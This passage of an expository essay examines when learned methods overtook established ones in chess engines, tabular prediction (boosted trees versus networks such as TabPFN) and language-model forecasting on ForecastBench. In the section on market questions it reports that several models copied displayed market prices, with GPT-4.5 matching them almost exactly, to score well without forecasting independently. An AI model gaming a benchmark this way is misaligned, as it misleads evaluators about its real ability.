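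The old slopes are unlikely to last either. Stockfish could now improve through better training data as well as better rules, and in 2021 its developers began training its networks on positions from Leela's games, so Leela's progress contributed directly to Stockfish's. Extending an incumbent's past slope assumes that its developers won't use the challenger's work, which is unrealistic when the challenger publishes its methods and the incumbent's developers can test a change within days.

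Stockfish could stay ahead even if Leela kept improving, because it only had to combine the useful part of the new method with its own search, which already worked very well. It kept winning the TCEC finals after 2020 and was still the champion in early 2025.

Zen had done something similar in Go. Brundage notes that an experimental version briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it had added neural networks. The forum thread *Zen19K 8d* reports a later version at 8 dan with a value network. According to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, Zen won the server's annual championship every year from 2011 to 2017. AlphaGo did not take part. A chart of those champions by name would therefore show no crossing during the years when neural networks transformed the game.

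### Did learning win in chess?

Whether the new method overtook the established one in chess depends on how Stockfish is classified after August 2020, when it added a learned evaluation to its human-designed search. The developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in early 2024.

| Comparison | Ahead after August 2020 |
|---|---|
| Stockfish against Leela | Stockfish, the incumbent |
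| Hand-written against learned evaluation | Learned evaluation |
| Alpha-beta search against tree search guided by a large network | Alpha-beta search |

Each row is a reasonable reading of "the learned method overtakes the engineered one", but they give different answers. The first is the most useful for someone deciding which program to install, the second for a programmer deciding whether to keep writing evaluation rules by hand, and the third for a researcher who wants to know whether a large network can make up for examining far fewer positions.

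AlphaGo presents the same problem with the roles reversed, because the challenger used the incumbent's search. Without search, its move-choosing network had a rating of 1,517, about 400 points below Crazy Stone. In January 2016, a forecaster who had predicted that "neural networks will overtake tree search" could have claimed success if AlphaGo counted as a neural network, but not if the network had to play without search.

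The forecaster can avoid this by naming the component and the test in advance. At the start of 2020, "An engine with a hand-written evaluation will win the last TCEC final of 2020" and "Stockfish will win the last TCEC final of 2020" would have looked like almost the same prediction, but only the second came true.

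## Prediction from tables of data: a crossing announced several times

Companies, hospitals and laboratories keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each fact. A common task is to predict one column from the others. For example, a bank may use a table of past customers' ages, balances, countries and whether they left to predict which current customers will leave. From 2019 onwards, several teams announced that neural networks had overtaken the established method for this task, but for years independent comparisons found that they hadn't. The evidence for a crossing became much stronger in 2025 and 2026, though mainly for one kind of table.

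### Boosted trees and their advantages

The established method is *gradient-boosted decision trees*. A decision tree sorts rows into groups with a series of questions, such as whether the balance is above 5,000, and makes one prediction for each group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their predictions. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the leading programs.

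Boosted trees learn both their questions and their predictions from data, so this comparison is between two learned methods, not between a learned method and hand-written rules.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows from each. They tried about 400 combinations of settings per method on every dataset. Tree-based methods were ahead at every tuning budget. Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to find out why:

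- They smoothed the values that the methods had to learn, which removed abrupt changes between similar rows. The trees became markedly less accurate, but the networks hardly changed. The networks had apparently been missing those abrupt changes all along.
- They removed columns that contained little useful information, and simple networks caught up somewhat. Adding columns of random numbers widened the gap again.
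- They replaced the columns with mixtures of all the columns. The networks then beat the trees. A tree benefits from columns that mean something individually, such as age or weight, while a simple network learns equally well from the mixtures and so gets no benefit from the original columns.

### Claims from 2019 to 2021

Sercan Arik and Tomas Pfister claimed in *TabNet* (2019) that their network, which learns what columns to use at each step, outperformed rivals on a wide range of tables. NODE, a network that imitates an ensemble of trees, appeared a month later, and DNF-Net, which imitates logical rules, in 2020. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) also lists SuperTML, which turned tables into images for a convolutional network. In early 2021, a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) gained attention as the best single model in a data science contest on the website Kaggle.

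Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, tested four of these networks against XGBoost on 11 datasets. Three datasets came from each of the TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net papers, and the other two appeared in none of them. The shortfall in the table is how far a method's error exceeded the best method's error on each dataset, averaged over the datasets its own paper had not used.

| Method | Error relative to XGBoost's on its own paper's three datasets | Average shortfall on other datasets |
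|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 1%, 2% and 4% lower | 10.5% |
| NODE | 2% and 7% lower, 0.5% higher | 14.2% |
| DNF-Net | 34% lower, 8% and 22% higher | 12.0% |
| 1D-CNN | – | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | – | 3.3% |

TabNet's advantage was small even on its own datasets, and it disappeared elsewhere. XGBoost beat all four networks on both of the new datasets. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that the networks' developers may have chosen datasets on which their models worked well, or tuned their models more thoroughly on those datasets. Either can produce an apparent crossing without any dishonesty.

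Two more networks, SAINT and FT-Transformer, followed in 2021. Both are transformers, the type of network used in language models. Grinsztajn and colleagues found in their comparison that both performed worse than the tree-based models.

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) ran a larger test of 19 methods, with up to 30 combinations of settings for each. Across 98 datasets, CatBoost had the best average rank for accuracy, 5.50, followed among the trees by XGBoost at 6.87. The best of the networks described so far were NODE and SAINT, both at 7.90, followed by FT-Transformer at 8.14 and TabNet at 12.69. But LightGBM was at 8.46, so a forecaster who had picked it to represent the trees would have concluded that the crossing had already happened.

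Nearly every method came first on at least one dataset and last on at least one other, so almost any new network could appear to win if there were enough datasets to choose from. On about a third of the datasets, moderate tuning of CatBoost also made more difference than the choice between trees and networks, so comparing a carefully tuned network with an untuned tree program reveals little about either method.

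### TabPFN, a network trained in advance

TabPFN, which appeared in July 2022, instead uses a single neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, which a program generates from random networks of cause and effect. The user gives the neural network the complete rows of a new table and the rows that need a prediction. It fills in the missing values in one pass, without further training. Researchers call a pretrained model of this kind a *tabular foundation model*.

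The first version was suitable only for tables of about 1,000 rows and could predict categories but not quantities. McElfresh and colleagues got around the size limit by giving it a random sample of 3,000 rows from each larger table. Its average accuracy rank was 5.89, just behind CatBoost's. On the 57 datasets with no more than 1,250 rows, it ranked ahead of CatBoost, with an average of 4.88 against 5.37.

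It was also ahead across all 98 datasets on log loss, a metric that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by a statistically significant margin. The pretrained network therefore beat the trees on one metric and lost to them on another in the same experiment.

### The hindcast from the end of 2022

At the end of 2022, a forecaster had no series of scores on a common benchmark. The nearest substitute was Shwartz-Ziv and Armon's average shortfalls. They published these all at once, so a strict hindcast has only one date, which is too few to fit a slope. A more lenient forecaster could date each shortfall by when its network appeared, which gives two records, 10.5 for TabNet in August 2019 and 7.6 for the 1D-CNN in early 2021.

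The second record was 4.2 points above XGBoost's 3.3, and the gap was closing by about 2.0 points a year. Extending that trend puts the crossing in the spring of 2023, or in the autumn of 2024 on a logarithmic scale. Both dates are rough because the two networks were averaged over different datasets. Each average leaves out the network's own datasets.

The later date is close to January 2025, when the second version of TabPFN appeared, but largely by coincidence. The 1D-CNN was unrelated to TabPFN, and the forecast assumed that networks of the older kind would keep improving. The 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested that those networks, like most challengers that start behind, weren't catching up.

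A common benchmark would not have solved the problem. McElfresh and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet, which had been adapted for tables in June 2021, and its average rank was 7.65. If these ranks had been available in 2022, a line from TabNet to ResNet would have reached CatBoost's 5.50 in the spring of that year, which had already passed. A line from NODE to ResNet would have reached it in about 2036. TabNet and NODE appeared a month apart, but starting from one rather than the other would have moved the forecast by 14 years.

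None of these lines pointed to pretrained models. TabPFN had only just appeared, and Grinsztajn and colleagues had removed datasets with fewer than 3,000 rows from the main independent benchmark, which excluded the tables TabPFN was built for. A forecaster could still have treated TabPFN's results on small tables as an early signal, like the first results of deep networks on small speech tests.

The obvious thing to track from then on was the size of table that TabPFN could handle. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers' company, Prior Labs, gives the largest sizes at which it considers each version the best available:

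| Version | Date | Maximum rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | July 2022 | 1,000 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 |

The first two entries in the table show a tenfold increase in two and a half years. Extending that trend gives 100,000 rows in mid-2027 and a million around the start of 2030. The first forecast was well over a year too late, and the second was more than three years too late. At the end of 2022, a forecaster had only the first entry and could not have calculated a trend.

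### The same tables with three different winners

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented TabPFN v2, which could also predict quantities and handle missing values. Prior Labs describes it as the first tabular foundation model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

In June 2025, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51. Methods get Elo ratings, as chess engines do, by competing on each dataset, where the method with the lower error wins. A random forest with default settings, another tree-based method, has a fixed rating of 1,000.

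Erickson and colleagues ran most methods in three ways: with the default settings, with the best of 200 further combinations of settings, and as a weighted ensemble of several of those combinations.

| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
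| TabM (network) | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 |
| RealMLP (network) | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |

TabM and RealMLP are recent networks that train from scratch on each table. With default settings, CatBoost led the better of them by 84 points. Tuning reduced its lead to 20, and ensembling put RealMLP 37 points ahead of the best tree program. Ensembling alone added 220 points to RealMLP's rating but only 14 to CatBoost's. Whether the networks had overtaken the trees therefore depended on the procedure, even in the same month and on the same tables. RealMLP's final lead was small, equivalent to winning about 55 percent of contests, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

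The lead also required much more computing time. Tuning and ensembling RealMLP took a median of almost two hours per thousand rows, compared with seven minutes for LightGBM. CatBoost with default settings needed only seven seconds. When Erickson and colleagues ran TabM and another network, ModernNCA, on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, about 16 percent of the training runs hit the one-hour limit. With a tight time limit and no graphics processor, trees were still the better choice in 2025, at least for tables too large for TabPFN v2.

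TabPFN v2's tuned and ensembled rating was only 1,414 because it couldn't run on every dataset, and Erickson and colleagues filled the gaps with the default random forest's results. On the 33 datasets within its limits, it won by a large margin.

The choice of datasets also casts doubt on the earlier comparisons. TabArena's criteria require a real prediction task and exclude duplicates and data that is not naturally a table. Only 1 of Shwartz-Ziv and Armon's 11 datasets, 12 of those from Grinsztajn and colleagues, and 13 of those from McElfresh and colleagues met these criteria. The trees' earlier wins therefore rested largely on tables that a later benchmark rejected, although this doesn't show that the wins were wrong.

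### From small tables to a million rows

By June 2026, the lead on small tables was no longer marginal. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena leaderboard figures that give TabPFN-3 a rating of 1,642 on 36 small datasets, compared with 1,389 for LightGBM, the best of the tree programs, after tuning and ensembling. That 253-point lead corresponds to TabPFN-3 winning about 81 percent of contests against LightGBM, and TabPFN-3 needs no tuning.

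For larger tables, more of the evidence comes from Prior Labs. In its report, TabPFN-3 is 100 points ahead of any other single model on the 15 TabArena datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 rows. The company also assembled 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows and at most 200 columns. TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees on these even when the trees had eight hours of tuning. The column limit matters because the network compresses each row into a fixed amount of information before comparing rows. Prior Labs acknowledges that this can become a bottleneck when a table is both very long and very wide.

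Another difficulty, besides size, is that TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the rows to predict resemble the training rows. In practice, a bank trains a model on last year's customers to predict this year's, and a hospital may use a model trained at other hospitals. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such tasks. According to *TabAbax* (2026), BeyondArena has 142 datasets, 27 of them with more than 100,000 rows, while TabArena has only two that large. *Beyond IID* concludes that pretrained models generalize well to many kinds of table but are "not yet fully general".

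In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claimed first place on BeyondArena's core set. But the model only matched the best rivals on datasets of up to 100,000 rows where the test rows come from a later time or an unseen group. The developers also evaluated the unseen-group datasets slightly differently from the official procedure.

The averages hide some large differences between tables. *FTFM* (2026) lists BeyondArena errors for each dataset. TabPFN-3 had a lower error than CatBoost at predicting which bank customers would leave, 0.124 against 0.129. On Amazon employees' requests for access to computer systems, CatBoost's error was much lower, at 0.113 against 0.149. On a million-row American Express table, both CatBoost and RealMLP beat TabPFN-3.

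### Has the crossing happened?

The strongest evidence for a crossing is that pretrained models without tuning now beat tree models tuned for hours in most comparisons. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 wins 80 percent of its comparisons on TabArena against each of the three main tree programs after tuning and ensembling. Other papers report similar results, support that the early networks never had outside their own papers. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender would lose. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the latest pretrained models won about 83 percent of the time on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks.

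The best case against it is that most of these wins come from tests that split the data at random, and that the people who build the models also run some of the tests. Two TabArena researchers helped create TabPFN v2, and one of them is affiliated with Prior Labs. Another helped develop RealMLP. The results from medicine are also mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer data but lower on MIMIC and eICU, two large collections of intensive-care records. On MIMIC, TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and XGBoost scored 0.819. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that the older methods did as well as the new ones.

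The evidence for a crossing is convincing for tables of up to about 10,000 rows when new rows resemble old ones, and fairly strong up to 100,000. For larger tables, and for predictions about a later period or a new group, the evidence doesn't yet show that one method is generally better.

Many users don't have to choose between the two methods. In Shwartz-Ziv and Armon's test, combining XGBoost with the networks gave the best result, with an average shortfall of 2.3 percent compared with 3.3 percent for XGBoost alone. Erickson and colleagues found that an ensemble of all their models beat every individual one, and they call the contest between trees and networks a false dichotomy. The two methods have also begun to mix, as happened in chess. For tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 uses a small tree model to select the most useful columns. It can also train an ordinary tree ensemble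 to imitate its predictions on a particular table, for users who need a familiar type of model or fast results without a graphics processor.

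## Language models against expert human forecasters: a dated prediction that came due

Most of the crossing dates in the earlier cases were calculated after the fact. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published an advance estimate of when large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would predict world events as accurately as the best human forecasters. Its central estimate was November 2026, and it gave a 95% confidence interval. In July 2026, the institute announced that language models had probably reached that level, but critics doubt that its comparison with people was fair.

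### How ForecastBench keeps score

In the institute's test, ForecastBench, forecasters give the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from applying a template to regularly updated records. An example is whether a country will have more riots next month than usual. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and one is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each kind counts for half of the overall score.

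The metric is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The established method here is forecasting by *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They answered 200 ForecastBench questions in July 2024, and the institute uses the median of their forecasts on each question. In the first comparison, the median was significantly more accurate than the best language model.

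Models have kept answering new questions every two weeks since then, but the superforecasters have not. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the market's error. If the market price implies a 70 percent chance and the event doesn't happen, the market scores 0.49. A forecaster who said 60 percent scores 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market.

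Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on an early set of questions and an old model scores 0.15. On a later set, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.17. The later set seems 0.05 harder, so the new model would have scored about 0.12 on the early one, 0.02 behind the superforecasters. Just as Go ratings depend on shared opponents, this comparison depends on forecasters who answered both sets, and each intermediate comparison adds some error. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

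### The forecast and its revisions

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101. They estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. Extending that trend, they projected that the best models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

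Extrapolating from the gap between the two scores would have given an earlier date, May 2026, because GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and closing a gap of 0.020 at 0.016 a year takes 15 months. The institute instead used a line fitted to several record-setting models. To reach 0.081 in November 2026 at the same rate, that line must have been at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was well ahead of it.

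The institute published new estimates twice before the July announcement. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds left the central date unchanged in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds moved it to a later date in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (March 2026).

| Published | Metric | Gap | Predicted parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
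| October 2025 | Brier score | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | 2.7 points | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

The gap in March was the same as in January, so the four-month delay probably came from revised scores for older models. The other two months came from a change of metric. The Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 at that time becomes 70.6. The index ranks everyone in the same order as the Brier score, but a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other. They also warn that the intervals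 cover only the uncertainty in fitting a line to a few models, and don't allow for the possibility that progress stops being linear.

In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus similarly projected from its own test that models would overtake its ordinary users' combined forecast by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### An overall date later than both of its parts

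Bastani and colleagues also extended separate trend lines for the two kinds of question. These lines reach parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and March 2026 on market questions, both earlier than the overall date of November. This seems impossible, because the overall score is the average of the two, and the average of two straight lines must reach the human level between the dates when the individual lines do.

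The likely explanation is that different models held the two records, OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.08 on both kinds, one model scores 0.09 on dataset questions and 0.12 on market questions, and another model scores the reverse. The best model on each kind is only 0.01 behind, but both models average 0.105, which is 0.025 behind. The human scores don't have this problem because the same group supplies both.

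The separate lines were therefore a better guide to what a developer could achieve by combining models. Dataset scores were improving by 0.020 a year and market scores by 0.015. The average of those two lines reaches the human level in about May 2026. The January update showed the same pattern, placing parity in June on dataset questions, August on market questions and November overall.

### The announcement of July 2026

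In early July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claimed that AI systems could now compete with top human forecasters. The institute responded on 16 July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from three developers whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters':

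| Developer | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. All four values exceed the usual 0.05 threshold, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead, because a test based on few questions can miss a real difference.

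According to the institute, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, one month earlier than it had predicted. Cassi's system then became the first to rank above them on market questions. A later analysis of the leaderboard dates this to 29 June, about three months later than predicted in October and one to two months earlier than predicted in January.

The institute gave substantial caveats. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its method of comparing them with current systems becomes less reliable over time. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped, so the results suggested parity more than an AI lead. The results could also change as more questions resolved.

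*AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025, had already claimed that its purpose-built system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. If that claim is right, parity came a month before the start of the interval the institute gave in October. But the evidence came from questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, reports a score of 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters over two past rounds. It calls the result inconclusive because a system searching the web may find pages written after the event. The system's developers estimated that this affected 1.65 percent of search results.

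### How good was the October forecast?

If parity came in July 2026, the October forecast's central date was four months too late, and its interval contained the right date. The interval was 25 months long, so this was not a very demanding test. The central date is more impressive when compared with other predictions from the time. Bastani and colleagues mention that the statistician Nate Silver had expected parity to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two.

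The institute also surveyed people about when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from other experts and 2033 from the public. The institute published these results in February 2026, less than five months before its announcement. The trend line seems to have been closer than any of the three medians, although beating a score is somewhat harder than matching it.

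The institute's revisions made its forecast less accurate. The dates it gave in March were eight and ten months too late, even though the announcement was only four months away.

The announcement also used an easier criterion than the forecast did. The forecast was for the date when the best model's score would equal the superforecasters', whereas the July claim was that the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A system usually meets the easier criterion first, so the date of equal scores may be later than July and closer to the forecast.

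### Plain models and forecasting pipelines

The October trend came from models that the institute ran with basic prompts and no access to news. Cassi's entry is a pipeline built for forecasting. The January version breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the web, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. xAI gave search tools to an early version of its Grok 4.20 model and averaged eight of its forecasts.

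The leaderboard accepts any method, so these systems were allowed, and in January the institute used xAI's entry to measure the recent pace of progress. But the slope published in October described improvement in plain models. It did not include the one-off gain from adding search and averaging, much as the trend lines for Go networks did not include the gain from adding tree search.

*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good pipeline improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If the same is true on ForecastBench, plain models would reach parity around April 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general models about six months behind specialized systems, which implies parity around January 2027. The October forecast was therefore a few months too late for the pipelines and probably a few months too early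 for the models it was based on. Both errors are small compared with those in the hindcasts for weather or Go.

### A human line last measured in 2024

The institute's forecast used a horizontal line for the superforecasters, which gave the models a clear score to match. But the forecast was therefore about matching what one group of people did in July 2024, which may not be the best that human forecasters can do now.

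If superforecasters had been improving by even 0.004 a year since July 2024, a quarter of the models' pace, the two lines would have met in August 2027 instead of November 2026. Human forecasters can also use language models. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. Superforecasters might gain less, but drawing their trend as a flat line means assuming they gain nothing.

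Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the 2024 exercise also underestimated superforecasters at the time. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that participants had many questions and little time, and that on average only about eight people answered each question. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the July announcement, adds that participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the institute also acknowledges that the human forecasts are old.

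Another objection is that the comparison favors the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out that a crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so a single model should be compared with a single superforecaster. This was a reasonable complaint about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

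The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although the forecasts behind it had not changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) attributes the fall to the way the institute converts adjusted scores into the index. The conversion adds back the market's average error across all questions, which rose by 37 percent as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' lead over the market stayed at 0.0173 throughout. A plot of their index over time would therefore wrongly suggest a steep decline in human skill.

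### Copying the market price

On market questions, the tournament gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Markets are usually accurate, so copying produces a good score without any independent forecasting.

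Copying market prices affected the trend as well as the ranking. GPT-4.5 set the overall record in October 2025 partly by copying, but once a model matches the price, more copying cannot improve its score. When the institute withheld the prices, models did much worse on market questions but improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice the published rate of 0.015 with prices. The published rate therefore mixed progress in forecasting with progress in copying.

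Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed price every time:

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Institute's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Institute's own models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Submitting the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than the displayed market price. Cassi's system scored better, so copying that price cannot explain its result, though the system may still rely heavily on markets. The January version compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if the two differed substantially. This improved its score by almost 0.01, over half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters. An entry could also look up a newer price before the deadline, and copying the price from the deadline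 itself would score 72.3.

The superforecasters were also shown the market prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations. On market questions, both the people and the programs could therefore start from a crowd's estimate and try to improve it. The comparison is fair, but a forecaster with no market to consult learns little from it.

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading systems, including Cassi's and Grok 4.20, with a simple rule that used the crowd's estimate where there was one and past frequencies elsewhere. On 400 questions, only the paper's own method beat that rule by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that the simple rule is hard to beat, although the test used questions that had already resolved, and developers have an incentive to make their own method look good.

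### The best of hundreds of entries

The superforecasters have one score on ForecastBench, while developers and the institute have submitted hundreds of entries. One participant in the institute's survey predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

To see how large this effect can be, suppose the human score is 0.085 and every AI entry has a true score of 0.095, so all of them are worse. Each entry's measured score also depends on which questions it happened to face, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A single entry has to be two standard deviations lucky to beat the humans. With more entries, somebody usually is:

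| Equally good entries | Chance that at least one beats the humans | Average score of the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.095 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.087 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.082 |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 0.080 |

With 500 entries, the best one appears to be 0.005 ahead of the humans when it is really 0.010 behind. On a fresh set of questions, its expected score would be 0.095 again. The table assumes each entry's luck is independent. But many entries answer the same questions or are versions of the same system, so the real effect is smaller than 500 independent attempts would produce.

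Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions. Good Judgment reports that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by mid-April as more questions resolved. But by July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. That result is harder to attribute to one lucky entry, although several of the submissions came from the same developer.

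Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, a more accurate benchmark than the older price forecasters saw. Of these, 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) were clearly better.

Dominus considers the uncorrected values fair for these two because other people had already singled them out. This is only partly convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the same leaderboard. The superforecasters were the comparison group from the beginning, so nobody selected them for a lucky score. But their result on market questions comes from only 57 resolved questions, and its 95% interval runs from barely better than the market to 0.035 better. The human score could therefore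 also move in either direction on a new set of questions.

### Newer human forecasts

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 score. No results from that round had appeared by early December. For now, the best evidence comes from Metaculus tournaments, which give professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hide the professionals' answers from the AI systems.

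*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the best AI systems with professional forecasters over six seasons. A score of zero means the two groups were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
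| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). This supports the institute's claim of approximate parity without relying on the old human forecasts or the difficulty adjustment. The result still depends heavily on the choice of AI team, since a team of all 274 systems scored −12.1. The professionals also did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

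A trend line would have failed on this series. In mid-2025, a least-squares line through the first four scores showed the AI team falling another 3.5 points behind every quarter, so it predicted that the team would never catch up. Within a year, the gap had almost disappeared. One reason may be that many early entrants used weaker models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the choice of model mattered most in those four seasons, and by autumn 2025, 34 of 39 surveyed developers were using one of the most capable models available.
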